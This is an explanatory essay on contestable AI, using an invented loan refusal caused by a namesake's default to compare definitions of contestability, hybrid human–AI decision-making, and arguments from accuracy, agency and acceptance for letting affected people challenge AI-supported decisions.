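# Contestable AI and decisions shared with the people they affect

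## Who takes part in an AI-supported decision

Contestable AI is the study and design of AI systems whose results people can challenge when those results count against them. Banks use AI systems to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to select claims for investigation, and hospitals to suggest a diagnosis or a dose. An official, manager or doctor usually still makes the final decision, or at least signs it. Researchers in the field ask whether the person affected can find out what the system returned, point out a mistake, and get somebody with authority to reconsider. Researchers in a related area ask whether that person could take part earlier, before there is a decision to appeal.

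The Dutch childcare benefits scandal of 2018 is a standard cautionary case. The government had introduced a self-learning model that sorted benefit applicants by risk to help officials quickly find likely fraudsters. According to Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, applicants could not learn enough about the model to understand their own situation, and thousands were falsely accused of fraud with no way to oppose or correct the accusation.

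A smaller, invented case is easier to take apart. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system takes her file as input and returns 0.56 as the probability that she will repay. The bank lends at 0.60 or above, so the loan officer turns her down. Her file lists a default, meaning a debt that the borrower failed to repay, but that borrower was another woman with the same name. (Real lenders usually want much better odds than 0.60. The round numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

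### The roles

The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person whom the decision concerns and affects. *Information That Matters* (2024) describes decision subjects as people who are affected by an automated decision and might want to contest or change it, but who do not necessarily use the system. The researchers recruited job-seekers to discuss a system that predicts employment, and retired people and their relatives to discuss a health wristband.

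The *decision-maker* is the person or organisation with the authority to make the decision and the responsibility for it. In a bank, the decision-maker can be hard to identify. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system: the creators; the operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs; the executors, who make decisions informed by those outputs; the decision-subjects; the data-subjects, whose personal data was used in training; and the examiners, who audit or investigate it. In the paper's loan scenario, the employee who meets the applicant is only an operator. The executors are more senior staff who decided in advance what the lender does with each result, so an applicant who disputes a decision with the employee may be talking to someone who had no part in making it.

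Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, make a similar distinction in public employment services. A strategic decision-maker chooses the algorithm and the social goals it should serve, while practical decision-makers, the caseworkers, decide what each job-seeker gets. These caseworkers have much more power than the clerk at the bank. If nothing limits how often they depart from the algorithm's recommendations, the strategic decision-maker cannot control which goals the service achieves. Calculations on a benchmark dataset showed a significant effect even when the caseworker could change only a limited number of recommendations. Someone who wants a decision changed therefore has to find out whether the person at the end of the process has the power to change it.

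The *system developer* designs, trains and maintains the system. The developer may be the bank or an outside supplier, and has little reason to meet the applicant.

*Third parties* include advisers, unions, regulators and courts. In the loan scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, the financial regulator and the ombudsman can investigate; in a bail case, the defendant's lawyers become examiners once there is an appeal. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) treats legal representatives as a group with their own needs, because a lawyer may have no means of auditing the system, or may be unable to make sense of the raw audit data. In interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's capacity to contest depended on their dealings with frontline officials and third parties as well as on their own determination.

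One person can hold several roles. When a doctor plans treatment with the help of an AI system, it is debatable whether the doctor or the patient is the executor, and Tomsett and colleagues report that they argued about it among themselves. The doctor acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the result, but the patient ultimately decides on her own treatment. A loan applicant, by contrast, is clearly not the executor of the lending decision.

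### From score to decision

An AI system's output is different from the decision it informs. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) distinguishes output, decision and outcome with a medical example. The system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome).

AI outputs take several forms. A score is a number for one person. A ranking puts people in order, so correcting one applicant's facts can move someone else down. A flag marks a case for attention, such as a transaction the system estimates is probably fraudulent. A draft is text, such as a summary of a client's file, which an official may rework or sign unchanged. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), federal departments must follow special rules when any of these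 outputs feeds into a decision about a client's rights, privileges or interests. The rules also cover tools that filter résumés down to an interview list.

A score turns into a decision by way of a threshold. Write *p* for the estimated probability of repayment and *t* for the threshold; the bank lends if *p* ≥ *t*. The estimate does not settle what this applicant will do. If the system is well calibrated, about 56 of every 100 people who score 0.56 repay. The threshold comes from somewhere else entirely. Suppose the bank earns *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that she does not. Lending pays on average when

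*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A threshold of 0.60 therefore suits a bank that loses one and a half times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 0.50, and the applicant would get her loan with the same file and score. The refusal could be wrong for two separate reasons. Her score of 0.56 is based partly on another woman's debt, and the threshold is based on the bank's view of its own risks, which she might also dispute, though with quite different arguments. Nobody knows what she would score without the default until somebody runs the system on a corrected file.

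Some of the choices come before either number. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that institutions first translate what they care about into something a system can compute: need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score, and opportunity an eligibility threshold. The bank in the example chose to ask whether an applicant will repay, when it could have asked whether she would repay a smaller sum.

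A decision is *AI-supported* if someone uses an AI system's output in making it, whether or not a human makes the final choice. *Solely automated* decisions are the subset that organisations make without meaningful human involvement, and European data protection law has its own rules and test for them. The Government of Canada defines partially automated decisions broadly, including those where the system only presents information to an officer, or settles one intermediate point, and the officer decides the rest. Its definition excludes systems that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

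In the loan case, an officer signs the refusal. The decision is AI-supported but not solely automated if she is allowed to depart from the threshold and has the time and information to do so. If she enters whatever the screen shows, her signature adds very little human judgment to the decision.

### Six points at which to be heard

The first stage is *setting the rule*, long before the applicant arrives, when the bank chooses what to predict, which data to use and where to put the threshold. People outside the organisation rarely take part in this stage. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, and 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect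 a group were not significantly more likely to have involved that group.

Developers also mostly brought outsiders in too late, to try a prototype or test usability after the objective was fixed. None of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed described working out a system's objective with its intended users or the people it would affect. Nearly all said that management, their own or the customer's, had imposed it. The percentages are rough because 99 of the 130 respondents came from a paid online panel. But the interviewees had volunteered and were probably keener on involvement than most of their colleagues, which makes their answers harder to dismiss.

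*Gathering the facts* comes next, and this is when the namesake's default enters the loan applicant's file. Tschiatschek and colleagues model the process as a chain. Some features of a person's full situation are recorded, and the algorithm uses them to compute a prediction, then bases a recommendation on that prediction. A caseworker then decides the treatment, which affects the person's later situation. The prediction can't reflect facts missing from the recorded features, though a caseworker who happens to know them may act on them. The loan applicant has the opposite problem, because her file records a default that was never hers. If the bank had shown her the file before scoring it, she would probably have caught the error quickly, since she is the only person involved who knows which debts are hers.

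The applicant can take less part in *producing the output*. She can supply inputs through a form or ask for a second run on corrected data, but she cannot intervene during the computation itself. She can have more say in *deciding*, at least where a human does it. An officer who sees a score of 0.56 against a threshold of 0.60, and sees that a single old default lowered it, could phone her to ask about the default before refusing.

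Then the bank owes her *notice* that it has refused, why, and what she can do next. If its letter cites only an insufficient score, she will not find out about the namesake. Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to build explanations that help the decision-maker, who uses the product, and much less incentive to give the decision subject information that she could use against the decision-maker's interests. The last point is *review*, in which somebody reconsiders the decision. This is what people usually mean by challenging an AI system. It comes after the refusal has begun to harm the applicant, who may already have lost the flat she wanted to another buyer.

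Public rules can impose duties at most of these points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood before its June 2025 amendment, required departments to test a system for bias before launch and check that its data were accurate and up to date. Departments had to tell clients beforehand that a system would play a part in the decision, explain the decision afterwards, and tell them what options they had for challenging it. For decisions with high or very high impact, a human had to make the final choice. Clients therefore received notices and explanations and could then object. At the earlier stages, the directive required departments to consult lawyers and, for all but the lowest-impact systems, qualified experts.

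### One human and one machine

In *hybrid decision-making*, humans and an AI system divide the work of making a decision. The term doesn't specify which humans, so they could include decision subjects (the people the decision affects), but in research they have mostly been the professionals who use the system.

*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, sorts the technical literature into three paradigms and illustrates each with a dermatologist looking for melanoma, a skin cancer. In *human oversight*, the system classifies an image of the skin and the dermatologist accepts or rejects the result. In *learning to abstain*, the system classifies some images and abstains on others. The simpler variety, learning to reject, sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, so the system abstains only when an error is likely enough to justify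 the penalty. Learning to defer also uses the dermatologist's record on earlier cases to pass her the images that she is likely to get right and the system is likely to get wrong. In *learning together*, the paradigm that involves her most, the dermatologist sees what the system relied on, such as a highlighted region of the image, and corrects it, and the system adjusts to her corrections.

Their basic model has one machine and one human. The machine receives features *x*. The human may see some or all of the same features and also has expertise *z*. A gating function *r*(*x*) takes the value 0 when the machine should answer and 1 when the human should, and training looks for the classifier and the gate that together minimise

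total loss = (1 − *r*) × machine's loss + *r* × human's loss,

where each loss measures error against the true answer and can include the cost of asking. Of the learning-to-defer systems that Punzi and colleagues tabulate by number of humans, 13 have a single human and four have several. The several are further experts, for instance a team of doctors from which the system selects one or more. Even among experts, they regard the handling of conflicting inputs as largely unexplored. The patient is present as an image, along with her complexion and other clinical data that the doctor may take into account.

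That is a fair simplification when the only question is whether a lesion is malignant, since the patient's opinion can't settle it, though she may know that the mole has changed since the spring. The problem is that the literature makes the same simplification nearly everywhere. Punzi, Setzu and colleagues' *Towards synergistic Human-AI collaboration in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, an earlier and shorter version of the taxonomy, starts from concerns about people affected by decisions, yet all three paradigms pair a human decision-maker or expert with an AI system. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), most studies of AI-assisted decisions look at a single exchange in which the AI gives a prediction and one user accepts or overrides it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) identifies the decision-maker's reliance on the system as the most frequently studied aspect of their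 interaction. Even Yurrita Semperena, whose subject is the people affected, defines hybrid decision-making as a process in which an algorithmic system leads and a human corrects its mistakes. Ji objects that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional, when it should also examine whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

In the loan case, the score of 0.56 is close to the threshold, so a well-built system might defer and send the file to the officer. She reads the same *x*, including the default, and adds her *z*, the years of lending experience from which she knows that people with defaults repay less often. She refuses the loan. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a scheme that compares a human's initial decision with the machine's and accepts it if the two agree. Such a scheme would now close the case because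 the officer and the machine agree. Their decision is mistaken, but the fact that would have exposed the mistake was in neither *x* nor *z*.

Later data will not easily reveal the mistake either. If the bank refuses a woman the loan, it never learns whether she would have repaid it. Besides pointing out the wrong debt, she could have told the bank whether she would accept a smaller loan or could offer a guarantor, but her file has no field for that.

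## What makes a decision contestable

The woman with the namesake can rightly object to being refused, because the default on her file is not hers. Whether the refusal is contestable depends on what she can do with that objection. A decision or system is *contestable* if the people it affects can challenge it and have it changed when the challenge is sound. Published definitions differ on who makes the challenge, at what stage, and how much an organisation has to provide before its decisions count as contestable.

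### From one prediction to the life of a system

Hirsch and colleagues gave an early definition of contestability in *Designing Contestability* (2017) as "humans challenging machine predictions". They were working on software that evaluates how well psychotherapists deliver therapy, and they wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement in case someone used the output as a blunt verdict on their work. They recommended testing the model for accuracy, making its results traceable, training its users and monitoring it after launch.

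Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that the therapist in that project was both the expert user and a decision subject. In a bank, the loan officer is the expert user and the applicant is the decision subject, and only the officer sees the system. Some of the work that followed the project focused on expert users. For example, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, recommend contestability as a way to keep health professionals actively engaged with the systems that advise them. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposed using "contestability" for experts' ability to question and correct a system, and "contestation" for decision subjects' ability to appeal. Later authors have mostly used "contestability" for both.

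Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, identifies two kinds of problem with the right to human intervention in data protection law. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, a person who has the right may lack the information to use it, or may get a reviewer with biases of their own. Almada proposes *contestability by design*, which makes the possibility of challenge a requirement at each stage of a system's life. People can then intervene after a decision, by asking a human to review it, and before any decision exists, when a representative sample of those affected helps design the system. At a bank, for example, someone in that group might have asked what happens to customers who share a name.

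Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that to contest a decision is to argue against its substance, and that the other side has to reply to the argument. Asking for human intervention or giving an opinion is not enough. Without a duty to reply, Sarra warns, the right to contest in European law becomes a "paper right" with no content of its own. A loan officer who reopens the file, looks at the same score and refuses again has intervened, but she has not answered the applicant's argument.

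*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines these ideas in the broadest of the main definitions. It defines contestable systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their life, from design onwards, with intervention taking place within a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people who control the system. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) replaces "intervention" with "dispute" in this definition. This is an improvement, because an engineer who retrains a model intervenes in it even if nobody has disputed anything.

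Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, take the opposite approach. They call a decision contestable if the person it concerns receives information on which she can base a demand to have it revoked. They use "revoked" loosely, to include review, correction or a rerun. The information has to be compelling, which could mean strong enough to trigger a review or strong enough to overturn the decision. They adopt the first, lower standard, so a serious possibility of error is enough. To keep the analysis manageable, they also assume that no human makes the final decision. If an officer refused an application after seeing its score, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score. The assumption leaves out a lot, because an officer, manager or doctor makes the final decision in most of the cases that people want to contest.

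### Alfrink's framework

Alfrink and colleagues built their framework from 19 papers published between 2016 and 2021. They picked out passages describing something that a designer or organisation could actually do, and grouped them into five features of a system and six practices for the people who develop and run it. These are the features:

| Feature | Who uses it | What it can involve |
|---|---|---|
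| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to limit what the system can do alone | A second system, outside the organisation, checks each result, and any disagreement goes to a human |
| Interactive control | Decision-makers, sometimes decision subjects | Overriding a result, or adding context that the data lack |
| Explanations | Mainly decision subjects | Why the organisation reached the decision, why it thinks the decision a good one, and how to contest it |
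| Requests for human review | Decision subjects, and third parties acting for them | A reviewer with authority to change the result, and ways for people with similar cases to act together |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties | Documents on how developers built the system, and figures on how well it performs |

The explanations have to be based on records. Alfrink and colleagues want an organisation to be able to reproduce each decision, which means logging the inputs, the state of the model and the decision rules at the time. With this log, the bank could find the namesake's default in minutes.

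The six practices follow the system through its life:

- *Safeguards in advance.* Before building anything, developers try to foresee whom the system could harm. They also settle what people may contest and who will be accountable.
- *Agonistic development.* The term comes from political theory, where it describes a politics that accepts conflict as normal and useful. Affected people argue with developers about data and modelling choices, repeatedly and not in a single consultation.
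- *Quality assurance during development.* Developers test for bias, sometimes in real settings, and leave time to act on what people tell them.
- *Quality assurance after launch.* Operators watch for unfair results and misuse, and treat corrections and appeals as evidence about the system.
- *Risk mitigation.* Organisations teach users and decision subjects how the system works and where it fails.
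- *Third-party oversight.* Regulators and civil society groups inspect the system. They can also examine trade secrets on behalf of people who may not see them.

Of the 19 papers behind the framework, 14 discuss requests for human review but only six discuss agonistic development, so the claim that contestability belongs in the design stage has less support than the claim that people need someone to complain to. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers recommend measures nobody has validated in practice, and that their own paper gives no directions for using the framework. Their first requirements for a new system are explanation and human intervention, but they set no minimum, so a bank that had four of the five features could not tell from the framework whether its refusals were contestable.

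### What Australians asked for

Lyons and colleagues looked for the views of a wider group, including organisations that would have to run the procedures. In April 2019 the Australian government invited comments on eight voluntary principles for ethical AI. The seventh, contestability, called for an efficient process for people to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm that affected them. Lyons and colleagues know of no earlier framework of this kind that made contestability a separate principle. Universities, community organisations, individuals and companies such as Microsoft sent more than 130 written submissions, and 116 of the senders allowed publication. Lyons read all 116 and searched them for words such as "contest", "appeal", "redress" and "compensation". She found at least one in 65 submissions and sorted the relevant passages by theme.

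The senders disagreed about what kind of thing contestability is. Some accepted it as a principle in itself, and a couple of these linked it with democracy. Others considered it part of accountability or fairness, or a tool that helps people exercise their autonomy. The disagreement matters in practice. Lyons and colleagues warn that if contestability is only a means to transparency, an organisation could provide an explanation, count transparency as achieved, and treat the challenge itself as optional.

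Submitters agreed much more about the purpose of contestability, which they said should be to protect individuals against a decision-maker who has more power and information. Many therefore wanted legislation to support it. The Law Council of Australia said there could be no proper contestability without enforceability, and numerous others asked for redress, such as a new decision or compensation. A forum at the accounting firm KPMG added that the burden should not fall on victims alone.

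Many senders also found "use or output" too narrow and wanted people to be able to challenge a system's training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups. Yet most proposed the process that already exists for challenging human decisions, which is an internal review, then perhaps an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. These bodies mostly review one decision at a time, so they are poorly suited to disputes about training data. Lyons and colleagues suspect that some senders chose familiar procedures because they could not imagine others. Only a few, including the AI Now Institute, proposed designing due process into the system.

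Most of the 65 submissions came from academia and the private sector, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks, and a worse one to the views of the vulnerable groups that such systems often affect most severely. They may be a fairly good guide to what refused applicants will be offered, because many of the senders are likely to run these procedures one day, and most of them already think of contestability as an appeal after the decision.

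### Recourse, explanation, justification and appeal

People most often confuse contestability with *recourse*, the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate the two by their starting assumptions. Someone seeking recourse trusts that the decision was correct and wants to know what to change about herself, whereas someone contesting it believes it is mistaken and looks for evidence. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative, while a challenge is adversarial, and an institution that fears liability may have reasons to hide its errors.

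Contesting a decision also requires different facts from improving one's chances next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview can act on that, but it gives him no grounds for complaint. If he learns instead that he would have got the interview had he been white, he can't change his race, but he has strong grounds for demanding a new decision. Huang and Grote conclude that no single explanation can be relied on to serve both purposes.

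Usage of the term "recourse" varies, so a bank that promises its customers recourse may or may not be offering them an appeal. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) defines recourse as the systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions, which would include many successful challenges. According to Lyons and colleagues, the paper then distinguishes recourse in a narrow sense, where the decision was correct, from an appeal against a decision based on faulty or incomplete data.

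An *explanation* gives reasons for an output or a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports interviews about public-sector AI in which participants connected explainability with understanding how a system works and who is in charge of it, and contestability with pushing back. An explanation may expose a fault, but *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) points out that the usual requirements for explainable systems do not oblige anyone to correct it. People can also sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation of the model, as in the case of the woman with the namesake, who needs a copy of her file instead.

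Huang and Grote use *justification* to mean whether it is defensible to use a whole system on everybody who applies. This depends on the model's track record and on whether its purpose and rules are legitimate. Experts have to check much of this, and the burden of proof lies with the developer and the organisation. But when a person contests an individual decision, she has the burden of finding the error. A model that is right about 95% of applicants may be justified and still be wrong about her. Huang and Grote criticise Alfrink's definition for covering both justification and the contesting of individual decisions, because evidence that would reassure the public about a system may be useless to someone it has refused.

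An *appeal* is a formal request to reconsider a decision already made, and is one of several ways to contest it. If the loan officer had phoned the applicant before refusing the loan, the applicant could have objected without an appeal. Appeals also vary in what they can achieve. In Australian administrative law, Lyons and colleagues explain, a merits review re-examines the facts, the law and the policy, and can produce a new decision. A court on judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful, and can at most order the original decision-maker to decide again.

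### Four test cases

Suppose a second applicant also scores 0.56, every entry in her file is true, and clearing an old credit card balance would lift her above the bank's threshold of 0.60. She needs recourse. Huang and Grote's definition clearly separates her case from a contestable one, because without an error she has no basis for demanding that the bank revoke its decision. The broad definition is less helpful, because the bank could adopt all eleven items in Alfrink's framework and still be right to refuse her. She could use the advice about the credit card, but the framework does not require the bank to give it. One of the optional forms of explanation, a tool for changing the inputs and seeing the result, might let her discover it herself.

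Her refusal is correct only in the sense that it follows from true facts and the bank's own threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, the bank turns away more good borrowers than bad ones among applicants who score 0.56, so she might still be a good borrower. In the formal levels of contestability that Freiesleben and colleagues set out, the strongest ground for contesting a decision is showing that it misjudged the person herself.

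The first applicant's refusal rests on false data, and recourse would harm her. A letter might advise her to pay off the default, which is another woman's debt. Huang and Grote discuss a similar applicant, Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because of a wrong or outdated debt-to-income ratio. They propose that the bank show applicants the recorded data and ask whether it is correct. The narrow definition is at its best here because it directs attention to that data, the one thing the applicant needs to see. Its low standard of proof also suits her, since the false default entitles her to a rerun whatever the result. She gets the loan if the corrected file scores 0.63, while a score of 0.58 means the refusal stands, this time on her own record. The broad definition also covers her case, through logs, explanations and review, but its long list of requirements is a weakness here, because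 a bank could consult its customers every year and publish its error rates yet still send letters that mention only an insufficient score.

When an unfair rule is applied accurately, the advantage reverses. For four years the Australian government ran a system, later known as robo-debt, that matched welfare payments to tax returns and automatically raised debts against people. The law required the government to prove a debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that people could take their notices to a tribunal, which overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system. The government kept using the system anyway. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action. Many people who received notices never contested them.

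Under the narrow definition, a person can challenge some unfair rules by contesting a single decision. Huang and Grote's example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose personality test results counted against him. If he can show that the test kept him from getting an interview, that his condition explains the result, and that the result has no bearing on the job, he has grounds to demand a new decision, because an accepted norm already rules out the reason for his rejection. A loan applicant who just thinks a threshold of 0.60 is too cautious has no such norm to appeal to. Freiesleben and colleagues expressly set aside disputes of that kind and hold decision-makers only to their own principles. Under Alfrink's definition, she could dispute the threshold through agonistic development and outside oversight, though winning would change the rule for later applicants and might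 not affect her own loan.

A defender of the narrow definition could answer that robo-debt supports keeping individual appeals separate from wider reform, because appeals were never going to examine the rule and should not have been expected to. This argument has some merit, because using one word for both makes it easier for governments to point to existing appeals as a reason to resist reform, which Lyons and colleagues, citing the AI Now Institute, report that governments have done. But the separation is safe only if someone does examine the rule, which took four years and a class action in Australia.

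In the remaining case, the person has a right of appeal but no information about the decision. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The private company that designed it refused to release the source code or the method, which it regarded as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union went to court. According to *Designing for Contestation*, they argued successfully that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations without sufficient information. On Huang and Grote's definition, these decisions were not contestable, and hearings would not have changed that. The broad definition gives the same answer only if explanation is required, but Alfrink and colleagues describe it as one of several features that contribute to contestability.

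However, the narrow definition gives an odd answer when the Houston case is reversed. If the bank sent the woman with the namesake her entire file, including the default, and then ignored her letters, she would have all the information she could want as a basis for her demand. The refusal would therefore be contestable by Huang and Grote's wording, because they count legal safeguards among the background conditions. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar problem in a survey by Sarah Myers West, where some social media users appealed against the removal of their posts and never got a reply. Alfrink's framework handles the bank's silence better because it calls for the organisation to make room to receive and answer disputes, and for a reviewer who can change the result.

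## Why affected people should be able to challenge decisions

Most people would say that a bank wrongs an applicant it has turned down if it sends her the whole file and then ignores her letters, but they might disagree about why. Perhaps the bank has missed an easy way to correct its records. Perhaps it owed her a reply whether or not the records were right. Or perhaps it was unwise to ignore her, because people accept bad news more readily when they get a hearing. These reasons support different kinds of appeal and face different objections.

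### Facts that only she has

The argument from accuracy has four premises:

1. Some decisions rest on mistakes about the person.
2. That person often knows facts that would expose the mistake, and the organisation does not.
3. If she can put those facts to somebody able to act on them, the organisation will correct more errors than it introduces.
4. The corrections are worth the time and money they take.

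Few people dispute that decision-makers make mistakes. *User Appeals*, a guide for online content moderators from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), acknowledges that no moderation process is fully accurate and lists correcting wrong decisions first among the purposes of an appeal. The person affected may also know facts that the decision-maker doesn't. In the loan case, the applicant knows which debts are hers, and nobody at the bank does.

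It is less certain that review corrects more errors than it introduces, because a reviewer can also replace an accurate output with a worse one. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them because of mistakes in their files, and all 1,000 appeal. The reviewer reverses 60 of the 100 mistaken refusals. If she also reverses more than 60 of the 900 sound ones, or about 7%, the bank ends up with more errors than it had before. In general, review reduces the number of errors when

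*sW* > *fR*,

where *W* and *R* are the numbers of wrong and right decisions under appeal, *s* is the share of the wrong ones that the reviewer reverses, and *f* is the share of the right ones that she reverses.

But people choose whether to appeal, and those who know of a mistake have more reason to do so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 people with mistaken refusals appeal and 120 with sound ones. The same reviewer now corrects 48 of the mistakes, so the review would do more harm than good only if she also reversed more than 48, or 40%, of the sound refusals. Whether review helps therefore depends on who appeals as well as on the reviewer's error rate.

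People who challenge a decision can bring facts that the system lacked. A bank reviewer who rereads the same file and disagrees with the score is trusting her own judgment over a system that may predict better than she does. If the applicant gives her a letter from another lender confirming that a debt in the file belongs to someone else, she has information that the system did not. The risk of bad reviewers is therefore a good reason to doubt a second opinion on the same facts, but a much weaker reason to refuse new facts. In a simple case, the bank can correct the file and run the system again without anyone overriding the score, though someone still has to decide whether the letter is genuine.

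*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that decision subjects prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence, which improves the chance of a favourable result. In its online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. If reviewers are easy to influence, appeals will raise *f* as well as *s*.

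Cost and delay cast doubt on the remaining premise, that the corrections are worth making. In Yurrita Semperena's interviews about holiday rentals, 21 people who had rented out their homes responded to a letter from a city whose system had flagged them. They generally had no objection to an algorithm making the first decision, which could save public money, but they insisted on a human reviewer if they contested it. A city could in principle pay for the reviewers out of the savings. Yurrita Semperena warns that the savings may not be enough, because a faulty system used at scale produces many cases to review. She concludes that a public body may have to stop using the system if it cannot find the staff to hear people properly. This seems right, because the cost of hearing people whom a system wrongly flags is part of the cost of running the system, and a city that leaves it out of the budget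 overstates its savings.

The interviewees were more concerned about the burden on themselves. They broadly agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One would have preferred city employees to contest the result before any letter went out. Another proposed that an official first contact the person to explain and discuss the reasons and then, if the flag was wrong, stop the system from flagging that person again. All 21 interviewees had university degrees and were responding to an imaginary letter, so people with less education or a real fine to pay might find the burden even heavier.

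Their complaint exposes a weakness in the argument from accuracy. On that argument, the decision subject matters because of the information she has, and an organisation could use this to justify releasing a carelessly built system and leaving the people it harms to find the errors. The argument also gives an organisation no reason to hear someone who has no new facts.

### A chance to answer

The argument from agency covers that person too. Lawyers have traditionally defended hearings because they catch mistakes and because an authority owes them to the people it judges. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, draws on this tradition to argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion from what she calls informed self-advocacy, roughly a person's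 ability to represent her own interests to institutions and find her way through their rules. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this ability and, as Huang and Grote point out, regards being able to contest decisions as central to self-advocacy.

The argument starts from the premise that decisions about loans, jobs and benefits determine much of what someone can do with her life. The second premise is that whoever makes such a decision should let her speak for herself if she can, including by answering the reasons against her. She cannot answer reasons she does not know, and her answer is worth little if nobody has to consider it. So the decision-maker must give her its reasons and respond to hers.

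A person can challenge a decision even if it contains no error. The second applicant, whose file is accurate, could tell the bank that its threshold is too cautious for somebody in her position. She would be entitled to a reply, but the bank probably wouldn't have to give her a loan.

Critics of the right to explanation reject the premise that an affected person must know the reasons for a decision, at least in the form AI researchers give it. Huang and Grote summarise these "institutional critiques", which include work by Taylor (2024) and by Karlan and Kugelberg (2025). The critics say the demand for explanation goes far beyond the transparency that people now expect from service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. They argue that nobody asks a loan officer for a complete account of how she reached her judgment, so requiring one for a model's decision sets a double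 standard, and institutions designed around it may turn out worse.

The objection succeeds against a demand for the full workings of a model, but the argument from agency requires only the facts that the bank relied on and the reason those facts led to a refusal. A bank should be able to supply both whether an officer or a model assessed the file. Huang and Grote add that *counterfactual explanations*, a common form that describes how different inputs would have changed the output, are easy to produce and do not require anyone to examine the model's internal workings. They are pessimistic about how many errors these explanations expose, but that problem is separate from the double standard.

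Critics also underrate how easily people can challenge a human official in person. They can interrupt, explain and plead without a statute giving them that chance. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), an interview study in four countries, participants thought that institutions became less flexible and less compassionate when they adopted algorithms to make their processes more regular and efficient. On that view, a formal right to contest an AI-supported decision partly replaces the informal chance to object that automation took away. Officials who give no reasons and hear no answers are open to the same criticism, and the remedy is to expect more of them.

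Other philosophers accept that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy but doubt that this interest alone can establish a right. Huang and Grote cite Grant and colleagues and Dishaw, who look for a more basic value underlying the interest, and Lazar, who thinks it must be combined with other values. Their doubt is reasonable, because people have an interest in many things that nobody has a duty to provide. A duty to enable self-advocacy is easiest to defend when the stakes are high and the person cannot go elsewhere. A welfare office that stops someone's only income owes them a hearing on almost any theory. That duty is harder to defend for a lender that refuses a holiday loan when the applicant can easily apply to other lenders.

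Decisions also need to become final at some point, because other people make plans based on them. A corrected ranking could take away a job that someone has just started. But respect for a person's agency requires a real chance to challenge the decision, and one chance may be enough. An organisation can set a deadline and limit people to one review, as long as the time allowed starts only once they have the reasons. The letter that Yurrita Semperena showed her interviewees contained a deadline, and one of them said it made no difference whether it was 30 days or six weeks. If a reversal would take something away from a third party, the organisation can offer money or the next available place. The case for finality is weakest when the decision is still in effect, as when an agency keeps collecting a debt that the person never owed.

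### Putting up with bad news

The argument from acceptance is meant for organisations that aren't persuaded by the arguments from accuracy or respect. It comes from research on *procedural justice*, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision rather than of the result. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes. They separated control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over what evidence and arguments the judge hears. People tended to think a procedure was fairer if they controlled the process, even though somebody else decided.

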